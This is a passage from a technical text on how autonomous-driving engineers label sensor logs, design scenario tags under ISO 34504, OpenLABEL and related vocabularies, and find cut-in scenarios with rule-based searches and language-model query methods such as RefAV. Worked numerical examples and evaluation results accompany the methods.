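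Lane assignment depends on the box, the ego vehicle's position and the map, and an error in any of them can put a car in the wrong lane. During a lane change it also affects timing. The car in the cut-in moves sideways at an average of 0.7 m/s, so a 0.5 m error shifts the moment at which it seems to enter the ego vehicle's lane by about 0.7 s. The gap at that moment changes too, assuming that neither driver changes speed:

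| Sideways error in the label | Apparent moment of entry | Gap at that moment | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 20 m | 4.0 s |
| 0.5 m towards the ego vehicle's lane | 0.7 s early | 23.6 m | 4.7 s |
| 0.5 m away from it | 0.7 s late | 16.4 m | 3.3 s |

A real lane change starts gently and is fastest in the middle, so the shift would be nearer 0.5 s if the engineers wait for the car's centre to cross the line. How often such errors occur depends on the dataset. Justo Miro and colleagues found that three standard deviations of sideways error came to 0.55 m in Argoverse 2 and 1.19 m in MAN TruckScenes, both public datasets. If the errors follow a bell curve, fewer than one box in 100 is off by 0.5 m or more in Argoverse 2, compared with about one in five in TruckScenes.

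Labelling rules can have a similar effect even when annotators follow them correctly. Aurora's boxes leave out small side mirrors, but Chen and colleagues found a Toyota Prius in the Waymo Open Dataset whose box included them and was 0.4 m wider than the car's body. With 0.2 m extra on each side, the box would touch the lane marking about 0.3 s sooner than the body would. A developer who combines recordings from several sources needs to check which parts of the car each source's boxes include.

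### What boxes cannot show

A car's track can show that it moved over, but not whether the driver indicated first. Indicators, brake lights and an ambulance's flashing lights appear only in the camera images, as do a police officer's hand signals or a cyclist's outstretched arm. Annotators have to look for these signals and may need more than one frame, because an indicator flashes once or twice a second and may be dark in the one they see.

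People can label simple behaviour fairly reliably, as in the exercise where eleven annotators chose between walking or standing, riding, sitting or lying down, and other activities. Intention is harder to label because no sensor records it. An annotator can see that a man at the kerb has turned his head towards the traffic and may judge that he wants to cross, but other annotators may disagree. Their disagreement is worth recording, since a driver at the scene might also have been unsure.

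The rest of the recording shows whether a pedestrian crossed, but annotators who have seen the pedestrian step into the road will probably also see the intention to cross in earlier frames, where a driver could not have known it. If a label is meant to record what was apparent at the time, playback should stop at the frame being labelled.

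## Choosing the tags

Once the labels are finished, the log contains a track for the car that cut in. To find that car again among thousands of hours of driving, engineers attach tags to it, such as "changing lane left". They first have to decide which tags to use.

Tagging mistakes matter more for some uses than for others. An engineer who searches for "rain" and also gets a few clips of wet roads under a clear sky loses only a few minutes. But to calculate how often cut-ins happen in rain, a developer has to know that every stretch without the tag was dry, and that nobody forgot to note the weather. Two companies that want to compare their counts have to agree on what "rain" means. If an ADS can handle only light rain, the tags must separate light rain from heavy, or engineers cannot match the scenarios to the ODD.

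### Tag trees

De Gelder and Op den Camp's 2020 list has tags for each road user's type, lateral activity (such as changing lane), longitudinal activity (such as braking) and initial position relative to the ego vehicle. Other tags describe the lead vehicle, the one the ego vehicle is following. The rest cover the road layout, static objects, traffic lights, weather and lighting.

The tags form trees, with general ones at the top and more specific ones below. An engineer can search for "vehicle" to test how an ADS reacts to traffic of any kind, or for "motorcycle" to test how it reacts to motorcycles. A specific tag implies the general one above it, so nobody has to add both to the same scenario.

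ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Scenario categorization* (ISO 34504, 2024) also arranges its tags in trees and has enough of them to describe the cut-in in detail. Suppose the motorway has three lanes and traffic drives on the right. The other car comes from the lane to the ego vehicle's right, perhaps to overtake a truck, and the ego vehicle's driver slows down to make room. Each arrow below leads from a general tag to a more specific one.

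| Subject | Tags for the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Other car: type | Vehicle → passenger car |
| Other car: longitudinal action | Driving forward → keeping speed |
| Other car: lateral action | Changing lane → left |
| Other car: initial position | In front of the ego vehicle; to its right → in the adjacent lane |
| Other car: initial direction and speed | Similar direction; slower |
| Other car: role | Leading → final role |
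| Other car: signals | Light → left signal light → on |
| Other car: visibility and outcome | Fully in view; did not collide |
| Ego vehicle | Driving forward → decelerating; following lane |
| Road | Motorway; straight; three lanes; right-hand traffic |
| Conditions | Daytime |

"Final role" means the car is the lead vehicle when the scenario ends. The table has no "cut-in" tag because the combination of tags already describes a car that starts in the next lane, changes lane and ends up as the lead vehicle. If a car starts as the lead vehicle and then changes out of the ego vehicle's lane, the tags describe a cut-out. The table also leaves out the 20 m gap and the exact speeds because they are parameters, which engineers measure separately.

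Each tag has to stay attached to the right road user. If a truck drives straight on while a car changes lane, a flat list of tags for the whole scenario would contain both "truck" and "changing lane", and a search for trucks changing lane would return the scenario by mistake. The OpenLABEL annotation format avoids this by storing relations. In ASAM's concept paper for the format, a relation connects an object, such as a car, to the action it performs.

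### Categories that overlap

In ISO 34504, a scenario category is a set of one or more tags, and a scenario belongs to it if it has all of them. Adding a tag narrows the category, so every scenario in "daytime and heavy rain" also belongs to "daytime". A category with no weather tag can include scenarios in any weather.

This overlap is useful because the teams working on rain and on trucks may both want the same cut-in. But adding up the tags' counts can count the same cut-in twice. If 90 of a library's cut-ins happened in rain and 60 involved a truck, between 90 and 150 different cut-ins have at least one of those tags, depending on how many have both.

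Sources differ more on tags within a single tree. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021), tags in the same layer are mutually exclusive, so their shares add up to 100%. ISO does not require this, so an engineer can tag the same road user as both "passenger car" and "disabled (broken-down) vehicle". This describes the road better, but the shares of vehicle types can then add up to more than 100%.

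A tag's place in its tree also affects what a search finds. ISO 34504 puts "motorcycle" under "cyclist", alongside e-bikes and skaters, so a search for vehicles that cut in would miss every motorcycle. The standard treats a broken-down car as a vehicle but puts "stationary vehicle", which can mean a parked car, under "inanimate obstacle". An engineer who searches only under "vehicle" could wrongly conclude that a library contains no parked cars.

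### Words or measurements

Most tags are words, although many of the things they describe can be measured. De Gelder and Op den Camp use lighting to show the difficulty with measurements. Under street lights, illuminance can vary 100 to 1,000 fold, so an engineer can learn little about the scene from a single lux reading. The tag "street lights" is much easier to apply and to search for.

The tags still need definitions, and ISO mostly leaves these to the people who use the tags. They may apply "faster" to any road user moving faster than the ego vehicle, or require a difference of, say, 1 m/s lasting at least a second. If "slower" is defined the same way, the car in the cut-in is "slower" under either rule, since it is 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle. A car doing 29.5 m/s would be "slower" under the first rule but "similar" under the second.

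Even "in front of" is ambiguous. ISO 34504 illustrates this with a bus and six cars at different positions alongside and ahead of it. One car is clearly in front and one clearly isn't, but whether the other four are depends on whether the engineer compares front bumpers, rear bumpers or centres. The choice matters little at a gap of 20 m. But a strict definition would exclude cars that cut in from a position level with the ego vehicle's bonnet, and those are some of the most dangerous cut-ins.

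ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Specification for operational design domain* (ISO 34503, 2023) requires an objective measurement for each condition in the ODD. It gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, and another whose top speed drops from 70 km/h in dry weather to 40 km/h in rain. A library with only the tag "rain" can help with the second system but not the first, whose limit depends on how hard it is raining. Rao and colleagues' list of what a scenario description needs also includes whether it is raining but not how hard, though they note that others can add this.

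When a measurement exists, it makes sense to store it and derive the tag from it. If a developer later changes the limit for light rain, software can recalculate the tags, whereas people who tagged by eye would have to watch the clips again. ISO 34504 allows for this by treating recorded properties as equivalent to tags, so a scenario with heavy rain belongs in the category "heavy rain" even if nobody attached that tag.

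### Tags that change during a scenario

The other car in the cut-in follows its lane, changes lane and then follows its new lane. A single set of tags for the whole scenario would include both "following lane" and "changing lane", without giving their order. The weather and the road can change too, for instance if it starts to rain or the ego vehicle takes an exit.

ISO partly addresses this by marking some tags as initial, intermediate or final. A visibility tag can apply if it was true at any moment. A car hidden behind a truck for a fifth of a second can therefore have the same tag, "fully blocked from view", as one hidden for four seconds, although the second is far harder for an ADS to handle.

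OpenLABEL can attach each tag to a range of frames instead. ASAM distinguishes actions, which last over time, from events, which happen at one instant. At ten frames a second, the lane change would be an action lasting about 50 frames, and the car's entry into the ego vehicle's lane would be an event in a single frame. Context such as "urban" can apply to all or part of the recording. Engineers can then search for rain during the lane change and exclude logs in which it rained only an hour earlier. But someone has to decide when each action starts and ends, and small labelling errors can shift those times.

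### Broad and narrow categories

A broad category such as "cut-in" collects many examples quickly but mixes very different events. It includes both a van that pulls in 60 m ahead and a car that squeezes in 5 m ahead. If an ADS passes 99% of the tests in that category, the 1% it fails could all be close cut-ins.

Narrow categories separate different kinds of events but soon have too few examples of each. Suppose a library has 880 cut-ins, of which 1% involve motorcycles and 10% happen in rain. If the two are independent, the library has about nine motorcycle cut-ins and probably only one in rain. There may be none, because many motorcyclists don't ride when it rains.

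Combining fine tags later is easier than splitting broad ones. ISO gives the example of a category that includes everything from a light to a fresh breeze. An engineer can quickly merge the four wind tags in that range, but splitting a single "windy" tag into four would mean going back to the recordings. However, finer tags take longer to apply, and people are more likely to disagree about them.

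The number of possible categories also grows quickly with each tree. The following count uses only the top-level tags for one other road user in ISO 34504:

| Tree | Number of tags |
|---|---|
| Road user type | 5 |
| Longitudinal action | 3 |
| Lateral action | 5 |
| Initial longitudinal position | 3 |
| Initial lateral position | 3 |
| Initial direction | 3 |
| Initial relative speed | 3 |
| **Combinations** | **6,075** |

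Including the nine types of road raises the total to 54,675. Separating day from night and dry weather from rain raises it to 218,700. A library of 100,000 scenarios would leave more than half of these combinations empty, even if no two scenarios shared one. With two other road users, there are over 18 million different pairs, even without considering the road or the weather.

Many of the combinations are impossible. A stationary road user can't be faster than the ego vehicle, and can't turn, swerve or change lane. Ruling these out removes 1,485 of the 6,075 combinations, nearly a quarter. Other combinations are possible but rare. People rarely walk along a motorway, but a driver who has just left a broken-down car may do so. Engineers therefore can't delete a combination just because the recordings contain no example of it. They also have to decide which combinations count before they can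 calculate what share of them a library covers.

### Standard vocabularies

Developers can take terms for their tag lists from the US pre-crash typology, the two ISO standards and OpenLABEL, though each serves a different purpose.

| Vocabulary | Purpose | How it describes the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| US pre-crash typology | Sorting crashes by what happened just before impact | "Vehicles changing lanes – same direction", if the cars crashed |
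| ISO 34503 | Stating where and when an ADS can operate | Only the surroundings, such as a motorway in dry weather |
| ISO 34504 | Sorting scenarios of all kinds | A combination of tags |
| OpenLABEL | Storing and exchanging labels and tags | Objects, actions and events, linked to frames |

The American typology gives each crash exactly one type. This makes the totals easy to add up, but forces a choice when a crash fits two types. If a car cuts in and brakes, and the ego vehicle hits it from behind, the crash could reasonably count as a lane change or a rear-end collision. Rao and colleagues report that only 27 of the 36 types belong to one of the nine groups. The rest are very rare, involve a stationary vehicle or lack the information for a clear definition. The "lane change" group also includes vehicles that are parking, turning or drifting.

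ISO 34503 sorts the conditions in which an ADS works into scenery, environment and moving elements such as traffic. A scenario also includes what the road users do in those conditions. A broad term such as "motorway" returns more scenarios in a search, but in an ODD it commits the developer to every kind of motorway listed under that term, including any the developer forgot to mention. Similarly, an ODD that names a fenced-off zone of a city includes everything inside the zone unless the developer excludes it.

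Unlike de Gelder and Op den Camp in 2020, ISO considers tests outside the ODD important, partly to check that the system does not switch on where it shouldn't. The tag list therefore also needs to cover conditions outside the ODD, such as snow for an ADS not designed for it.

ASAM (2021) developed OpenLABEL, released in November 2021, because companies described the same objects in different ways, which made sharing data very difficult. It consists of a file format and a standard set of tags. One version of the tag set, published as ASCS's *openlabel Properties*, has 243 classes, covering behaviour such as flashing the headlights as well as administrative details. Many entries in GAIA-X 4 PLC-AAD's *openlabel Classes* refer to BSI PAS 1883, a British specification for describing ODDs. Even with a common file format, according to ASAM, one annotator may write "Person" and another "Pedestrian"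 unless the labelling tool restricts their choices or the file links to a shared vocabulary.

Commercial tools can have similar problems. The tag list in *Tag-based scenario search*, from the scenario-testing software company Foretellix, has separate entries for "ADJACENT VRU" and "ADJACENT VRUS" (VRU stands for vulnerable road user). An engineer who searches for only one may miss the scenarios filed under the other.

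ISO 34504 could bring the lists closer together because it draws on both ISO 34503 and OpenLABEL. In TNO's *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), de Gelder expects the industry to adopt the standard widely and thinks regulators may refer to it. He also notes that it gives examples of how to apply the tags, but not instructions. Two companies could follow the standard and still get different counts from the same log, for example by defining "in front of" differently.

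### Situations nobody has named

A fixed list of tags can hide events that nobody anticipated when writing it. For example, ISO 34504 has tags for a motorcycle and a lane change, but its lateral actions do not include riding between lanes. If a motorcycle rode between two lanes and then moved in front of the ego vehicle, an annotator would have to tag the riding between lanes as "swerving", which means moving partly into the next lane, or "other". The event would then be in the library under a misleading name, and nobody looking at the totals would notice the gap. Foretellix does have an entry for motorcycles splitting lanes.

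Both ISO standards allow users to add tags that don't conflict with the existing ones. ISO 34503 also calls for users to put each addition in the right place in the hierarchy and justify it. ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that can happen where the vehicle operates.

To find gaps in a tag list, engineers can pick random stretches of untagged driving, ask people to describe them in their own words, and see which descriptions have no matching tag. They can also track how often annotators choose "other". Engineers can now also use language models to search recordings with free text for events that have no tag.

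Random checks work well for common situations but poorly for rare ones. If a situation occurs in one stretch out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 stretches has only about a 10% chance of including it. Upload triggers can catch some of the events that the sample would miss.

A new tag applies only to new recordings until engineers add it to the old ones. If they create a tag for motorcycles riding between lanes but don't add it to old recordings, a search for that tag will miss any earlier cases. Engineers can tag old recordings only if the developer kept the necessary data. Vehicle tracks are enough to find motorcycles between lanes, but tagging a police officer's hand signals requires the original images.

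## Finding scenarios with rules over tags

After choosing their tags, engineers need software to attach them to the log and then search for scenarios. Many write rules for this, such as "a car is braking if its speed falls by more than 1 m/s." *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) lists rules among the most common methods, partly because people can read them.

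*Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) describes one version in detail. The software first tags every moment of the log, then searches for the combinations of tags that make up each scenario category. Because the categories share these tags, the software has to identify a lead vehicle only once, even though many categories involve one. The search also works on tags from other sources, such as drone footage or human annotators.

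### Tagging every moment

A simple threshold on acceleration fails to identify when a car speeds up or brakes, because measured speeds contain small errors that become large when software calculates acceleration from neighbouring readings. The team's log had 100 readings a second. If noise makes two successive readings differ by 0.02 m/s at a steady speed, the calculated acceleration is 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2 m/s², about what a driver uses to pull away briskly. If acceleration is calculated over a full second instead, the same error produces only 0.02 m/s².

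The rule therefore compares the current speed with the lowest speed in the past second:

v⁺(k) = v(k) − min[v(k − 100), …, v(k)]

Here v(k) is the speed at reading k, and 100 readings make up the 1 s window. A period of acceleration starts at reading k if four conditions hold:

1. The vehicle is not already accelerating.
2. v⁺(k) is at least 0.1 m/s, which is the threshold of 0.1 m/s² multiplied by the 1 s window.
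3. The speed does not fall below v(k) in the next second.
4. The speed changes by more than 1 m/s between the start and the end of the acceleration.

All four conditions must hold for the method to make sense, although the paper says that "any" of them is enough. If one were enough, the software would immediately tag every car that was not accelerating as accelerating. The acceleration ends when the speed rises by less than 0.1 m/s over the following second. For braking, the software uses the highest speed in the past second instead of the lowest, and it tags everything else as "cruising". It also removes any cruising period shorter than 4 s, so that a driver who briefly eases off the brake does not appear to have braked twice.

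If the ego driver in the cut-in brakes at 0.6 m/s² to match the other car's 25 m/s, the speed drops by 0.1 m/s in 0.17 s, so the tag "decelerating" starts almost at once and lasts about 8 s. If the driver had slowed by only 0.8 m/s in total, the tag would have remained "cruising".

The software detects the ego vehicle's own lane changes from the camera's measurements of the distance to the lane line on each side. When the car crosses the line on its left, that line becomes the one on its right, and both distances jump by about a lane's width. The software records a lane change if both jump by more than 1 m in the same direction between two readings. Glare hid the lines from the test car's camera during a lane change under a flyover, so when the camera loses the lines, the software compares the last distances before the gap with the first ones after it.

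The software tracks other vehicles only as they move into or out of the ego vehicle's lane. When one of them crosses a lane line, the lane change is taken to start at the last moment before the crossing when the vehicle had moved sideways by less than 0.25 m in the past second. It ends at the first moment after the crossing when the vehicle will move sideways by less than 0.25 m in the next second. Further limits, based on lane width, deal with vehicles that cross several lanes at once or drift over very slowly.

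The closest vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane gets the tag "leader" if its time headway is below a set limit. Time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, so the car in the cut-in has a headway of 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 s. The paper's list of parameter values leaves out the headway limit.

The software also tags whether each vehicle is ahead of or behind the ego vehicle and which side it is on. To tag the road, it looks up the ego vehicle's position in OpenStreetMap and applies "highway" if the map classes the road as a motorway. A vehicle gets no tags while the sensors have lost track of it.

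### Matching a sequence of tags

De Gelder and colleagues write each scenario category as a sequence of items. An item lists the tags that the ego vehicle, the other vehicle and the road must have at the same moment, and can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The items must follow one another without a break.

Their cut-in has two items. In both, the ego vehicle follows its lane on a motorway while another vehicle changes lane to the left or right. The other vehicle is the lead vehicle only in the second item.

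As an example of the search, suppose the car cutting in takes 5 s to move 3.5 m sideways along a smooth S-shaped path, and its centre crosses the lane line halfway through. The ego vehicle has the tag "following lane" and the road the tag "highway" throughout.

| Time since the car began to move over | Tags of the other car | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.15 s | Following lane; no leader | None |
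| 1.15 to 2.5 s | Changing lane left; no leader | Item 1 |
| 2.5 to 3.85 s | Changing lane left; leader | Item 2 |
| After 3.85 s | Following lane; leader | None, so the cut-in has ended |

The software has found the cut-in, but the match lasts only 2.7 s because the car moves sideways too slowly at the beginning and end to pass the 0.25 m test. An engineer who took the duration of the lane change from the tag would get about half the true value. The match also ends long before the ego driver has finished braking, so engineers who want to keep the driver's response have to cut out a longer piece of the log than the search returns.

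The definition also includes some events that engineers may not want. A car that crosses the ego vehicle's lane on its way to an exit is briefly the lead vehicle, so it matches both items. Reichenbächer and colleagues treat this as a separate scenario, the "cut-through", in which the car makes a second lane change in the same direction.

### The test on four hours of driving

De Gelder and colleagues tested the method on four hours of driving, mostly on motorways. Different people drove the same car along a set route. The car had three radars and one camera, and software predicted the positions of vehicles that left their view on either side. The team searched for cut-ins and a category called "overtaking before lane change".

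The results use three common measures. Recall is the share of the real events that the software found, while precision is the share of its finds that were real. F1 combines them in a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Category | Real events | Found | Missed | False finds | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 36 | 33 | 3 | 3 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
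| Overtaking before lane change | 19 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 95% | 100% | 97% |

These are good results for such simple rules, but with only 36 cut-ins in the sample, the true recall on similar roads could plausibly be between 78% and 97%.

All the errors came from the data, not the search logic. The search missed one cut-in because another vehicle blocked the view. It missed two other cut-ins and the overtake because the vehicles came out of the blind spots beside the car. The three false cut-ins came from inaccurate lane line measurements, which put a car in the wrong lane.

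The software reported 36 cut-ins, which matched the true number only because it missed three and wrongly reported three others. A developer who needed only the rate, nine cut-ins an hour, would have got the right answer by luck. But the library would include the three false cut-ins and leave out the three real ones. The two missed vehicles that came out of the blind spots probably pulled in close to the ego vehicle, so the library would also make cut-ins look slightly gentler than they were.

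How much false matches and missed scenarios matter depends on the purpose. Someone looking for interesting tests can watch the matches and discard the false ones, but will never see the scenarios the software missed. If nobody removes a false match, it can make a test set seem to cover conditions it lacks.

### Extending the method to city streets

The tags from 2020 suit motorways, where vehicles rarely stop and nobody crosses on foot. *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (Guo, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic. Before tagging, the software smooths the speeds and fills gaps in each track by drawing a straight line between the positions on either side. Filling gaps helps because a search for back-to-back items fails if a vehicle loses its tags for even an instant. The software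 can't fill in a track before the sensors first see the vehicle, because there is no earlier position to start from.

They used three classes of tags:

| Class | Tags | How the software assigns them |
|---|---|---|
| What a road user does | Accelerating, decelerating, cruising, standing still, reversing; turning left or right, going straight | The 2020 rules for changes of speed; a turn is a change of heading of more than 45° |
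| How it relates to the road | Approaching, entering, staying on or leaving a place such as a pedestrian crossing | The share of the road user's box that overlaps the place, and a projection of its path over the next 3 s |
| How two road users relate | Close proximity, estimated collision | Boxes of twice the length and width overlap, or projected boxes overlap within 5 s |

The projections assume that every road user keeps the same speed and rate of turn. A car already in the ego vehicle's lane, 20 m ahead and 5 m/s slower, would get the tag "estimated collision" because contact is 4 s away. At 30 m it would not, because contact is 6 s away. The activity tags don't capture cut-ins, because a car changing lanes on a motorway turns only a few degrees and counts as "going straight". An engineer would have to find cut-ins by looking for a car that enters the ego vehicle's lane.

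Guo and colleagues thought the dataset was too large to check by hand, so they first tested the rules in CARLA, a driving simulator that records exactly what happened. The software made no errors in 30 simulations. This shows that the rules work as intended, but a simulator's exact positions are much easier to work with than tracks from a real street.

On the real data, the software extracted 215,090 scenarios in three categories, which made up about 50%, 12% and 38% of the total. One category contains vehicles and cyclists that pass close to each other while both go straight. The team inspected 116 randomly chosen scenarios and found no mistakes. With a sample of that size, up to about 2.5% of the extracted scenarios, or around 5,500, could still be wrong. The check measured only precision. Nobody searched the rest of the dataset for scenarios the software had missed, so its recall on real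 streets is unknown.

### Patents and commercial tools

*Systems and methods for a scenario tagger for autonomous vehicles*, a US patent filed in May 2018 and granted in August 2021, describes a similar system that searches the logs of a whole fleet. The inventors are Steffon Charles Davis and Andrew Joel Duberstein, and the owner is UATC, LLC, of San Francisco. UATC seems to have belonged to Uber's self-driving business, which Aurora bought, because GreyB, a patent research firm, lists law firms for UATC's filings under both Uber's and Aurora's names.

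The patented system uses "attributes", which work like tags, to describe the lane, the vehicle's manoeuvre, the other road users and how those road users move. A pedestrian walking towards a vehicle that is turning right at a junction is a different scenario from a pedestrian walking away from it. Simple rules or look-up tables can assign the attributes. For example, the software may record a right turn when the indicator is on and the steering wheel is at a sharp angle. The patent suggests a trained model for things that rules handle badly, such as recognising an ambulance.

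The main difference from the 2020 method is that the system can also work without a list of categories. It counts which attributes occur together, reports the most common new combinations, and lets engineers decide which, if any, should become scenarios. This is central to the patent because every independent claim, which defines what the patent protects, requires at least one scenario to come from a new combination. The approach helps find unforeseen combinations of known attributes, but not behaviour that no attribute describes.

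UATC received a second patent in July 2023, according to Justia's *Patents Assigned to UATC, LLC*. The claims of *Systems and methods for a scenario tagger for autonomous vehicles* (2023) also cover generating a simulation from a combination of attributes found in a log. The patents propose checking samples of the output against the logs and looking for events that no scenario yet describes. They explain how such a system could work, but that isn't evidence of its accuracy.

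Motional, a robotaxi developer, explained in *Technically Speaking* (2022) how its engineers search logs by attribute, using cut-ins as an example. Foretellix converts logs and simulation runs to the same format, removes noise from the logs, and applies the same scenario definitions to both, so engineers can compare simulated cut-ins with those on the road.

### Checking requirements on the same recordings

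Rules that can find a cut-in in a log can also check whether the vehicle handled it properly. In *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schallau, Schmid and colleagues (2025) tried this with three one-tenth-scale model cars that followed one another around an oval track. Each car adjusted its speed and steering using radio messages from the one in front. The team recorded 30 laps, about eight minutes of driving.

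Their software divided the recording into stretches of acceleration and braking, 673 for the second car and 622 for the third. It tagged each stretch with the part of the track, the distance to the car in front, and the car's speed, acceleration and steering. They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that hold at some moment, at every moment or for a share of the time. For example, a stretch is labeled "hard steering" if the angle exceeds 10° at any point, and "maximum velocity" if the speed is above 2.75 m/s for at least half the stretch. Other rules checked requirements, such as that no car should brake harder than 3 m/s².

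The cars broke the braking requirement 64 times, mostly in or just before the tight curve. The tags showed that the cars had to brake hard to stay on the track because they entered this curve too fast and ran wide. Three times, the third car lost contact with the one in front and nearly left the track as it cut across the curve.

Another check failed 126 times and exposed a previously unknown bug. Each car should have sent a message whenever its speed changed by more than 0.05 m/s. The programmers had forgotten to ignore the sign of the change, so the cars sent messages when they sped up but not when they slowed down. A tagging rule with the same mistake would find acceleration but miss all braking, which is a good reason to test rules on examples with known answers.

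The same approach could give a pass or fail verdict for every cut-in that an ADS met on the road, without staged tests. It needs recordings of the ADS itself, because verdicts from a manual drive would be about the human driver. Schallau and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some thresholds from experience, and that a motion capture system tracked the model cars far more precisely than a real car's sensors would. Eight minutes of driving on a small track shows that the idea works, but gives little evidence of how well it would handle the missing and jittery object tracks in real motorway recordings.

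### Thresholds, new categories and hidden vehicles

Rules let an engineer trace every scenario they find back to the numbers behind it. If the software reports a cut-in that didn't happen, the engineer can see which lane-line reading was wrong. The same rules also give the same result each time they run on the same log, so if the count changes between two months, the cause is the traffic, the driving or the data, not the search. *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering* (2026) cites research in which even simple rules were about as accurate as machine learning.

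The same paper warns that rules can be sensitive to their thresholds, and many thresholds have no obvious right value. If a van pulls in 60 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, the headway is 2 s. With a headway limit of 1.5 s, the van never becomes the lead vehicle and the software does not count a cut-in, but with a limit of 3 s it does. Since rerunning the rules takes little computing time, developers can try several limits and report how much the count changes. They should also store the limits with the results, because the results can't be compared later without them.

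A new category needs either a new combination of existing tags, which takes minutes, or new tags, which take programming and testing. De Gelder and colleagues stress how easy it is to combine existing tags, but they list tags for turning, pedestrians and cyclists as future work. Guo and colleagues had to write new rules when they moved from motorways to city streets. Some concepts are hard to define with a rule, and others, such as a flashing indicator, are visible only in the images. Ho (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes rule-based mining as the classic approach that Motional is moving beyond with machine learning. *Why Braking?* (2025) keeps rules for the basic tags and passes the results to a language model, which describes and classifies the scene.

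Rules also depend on complete data, and production cars often record less than a research vehicle. The Mercedes-Benz recordings that Reichenbächer and colleagues searched did not include the other cars' positions relative to the lane lines. Their software therefore treated any change in which vehicle was directly ahead as the middle of a lane change, and assumed the lane change had started one second before and ended one second after. As a result, a car that briefly moved over and then went back counted as a cut-in.

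Curves caused another problem because the car's sensors assigned vehicles to lanes only by their distance to the left or right. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, the lane 60 m ahead has shifted sideways by 1.8 m, about half its width, so vehicles overtaking on the outside of the bend could appear to be straight ahead. The team limited its tests to straight roads and presented the method as a proof of concept.

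Poor data is most common in heavy traffic, where trucks hide other vehicles, cars drive close alongside and trackers confuse one vehicle with another. Cut-ins also leave the least room in heavy traffic, so errors are more common among the tightest ones. If the software found 95% of cut-ins in light traffic but only 80% in heavy traffic, comparing the measured cut-in rates would make heavy traffic look about 16% less prone to cut-ins than it is. Sensors that cover the sides of the car would remove many of the blind spots in the 2020 test, but trucks would still hide some vehicles from them.

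De Gelder and colleagues suggest adding missing tags and correcting wrong ones with methods from language processing, which can guess a missing word from its neighbours. A simpler safeguard would be to flag every vehicle that becomes the lead vehicle at close range without a recorded lane change, and have a person watch the video. Developers also need to measure recall separately for light and heavy traffic. To do this, people have to watch stretches of the original recording, because the search results don't include the cut-ins the software missed. To measure a recall of about 92% to within five percentage points, they would need to find around 113 real cut-ins. At nine an hour, that would take almost 13 hours of driving for each level of traffic.

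## Finding scenarios with language models

Hand-written rules find only the categories engineers wrote them for. With a language model, an engineer can instead type a description, such as "a car moves into our lane close ahead", and software searches the logs for it. Argoverse's *AV2 2025 Scenario Mining Challenge Announcement* (2025) sets this as a competition task. Entrants' software must determine whether the described scenario happens in a log, when it happens and which road users are involved.

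Some systems compare the description directly with the recorded images. Others have a language model write a short program that filters road users' tracks.

### Comparing images with text

CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. A picture of a snowy road and the words "driving in the snow" get similar embeddings. Their similarity is usually measured as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A developer can calculate the embeddings of all recorded images once and store them, so each new search only has to compare the embedding of the search phrase with the stored ones, which is quick. The developer can find snowy scenes this way even if nobody created a "snow" tag beforehand.

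Embedding search works best for things that a single picture shows clearly. A car touching a lane line in a still image could be entering the lane, leaving it or drifting. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) tested embedding search by cropping the camera images to each tracked road user and comparing the crops with the query. They attribute its poor results to missing context, because a crop leaves out most of the surroundings and the moments before and after.

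Converting the images to text before searching has a similar weakness. In the supplement to *RefAV*, Davidson (2026) describes a method in which a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, wrote a caption for each road user, and software compared the captions with the query. The query "car to the left of a pedestrian" was very similar both to a caption about a vehicle on the left and to one about a person on the right. Both captions fit the same scene, so the search could return the pedestrian instead of the car.

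### Writing a program for each query

Davidson, Ramanan and Peri's method, RefProg, gives a language model the query, a list of functions with explanations, and a few examples. The model writes a short Python program, which software runs on the tracks. The functions cover what a road user is doing, how it relates to other road users and the map, and the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". They work much like the tags in a rule-based search, except that the model chooses how to combine them.

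For the cut-in, where the other car comes from the right, the program could work like this:

1. `get_objects_of_category` collects all the vehicles and, separately, the ego vehicle.
2. `changing_lanes`, with the direction set to "left", keeps the moments when a vehicle is moving one lane to the left.
3. `has_objects_in_relative_direction` keeps the moments when the ego vehicle is behind that vehicle and no more than 30 m away.
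4. `in_same_lane` keeps the moments when both are in the same lane.
5. `scenario_and` returns the vehicles and moments that pass all three tests.

This program finds the car, but probably only for the second half of its lane change, because the car isn't in the ego vehicle's lane before then. More seriously, the program also returns cut-outs, because a car that starts directly ahead of the ego vehicle and moves out to the left passes the same tests during the first half of its lane change. To exclude cut-outs, the program must check that the car was in a different lane earlier. This check needs extra code because none of the listed functions puts events in order.

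### How the RefAV benchmark came about

RefAV uses Argoverse 2, a public dataset with 1,000 logs of 15 to 20 seconds each, about 4.2 hours of driving. The dataset includes detailed maps and human labels of road users for every tenth of a second. The researchers wrote 28 basic functions, guided by a list of traffic situations from nuPlan, a benchmark for software that plans a vehicle's path.

The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet combine the functions into new programs and describe each one in words. Describing a program is easier than writing one to fit a description, because many sentences can describe one program but few programs fit a given sentence. Running the programs on the human-labelled tracks produced more than 50,000 matches. The researchers kept 8,000 varied ones and added 2,000 cases in which the described scenario doesn't occur. Each of the benchmark's 10,000 queries pairs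 a description with a log, and the same description can appear with several logs.

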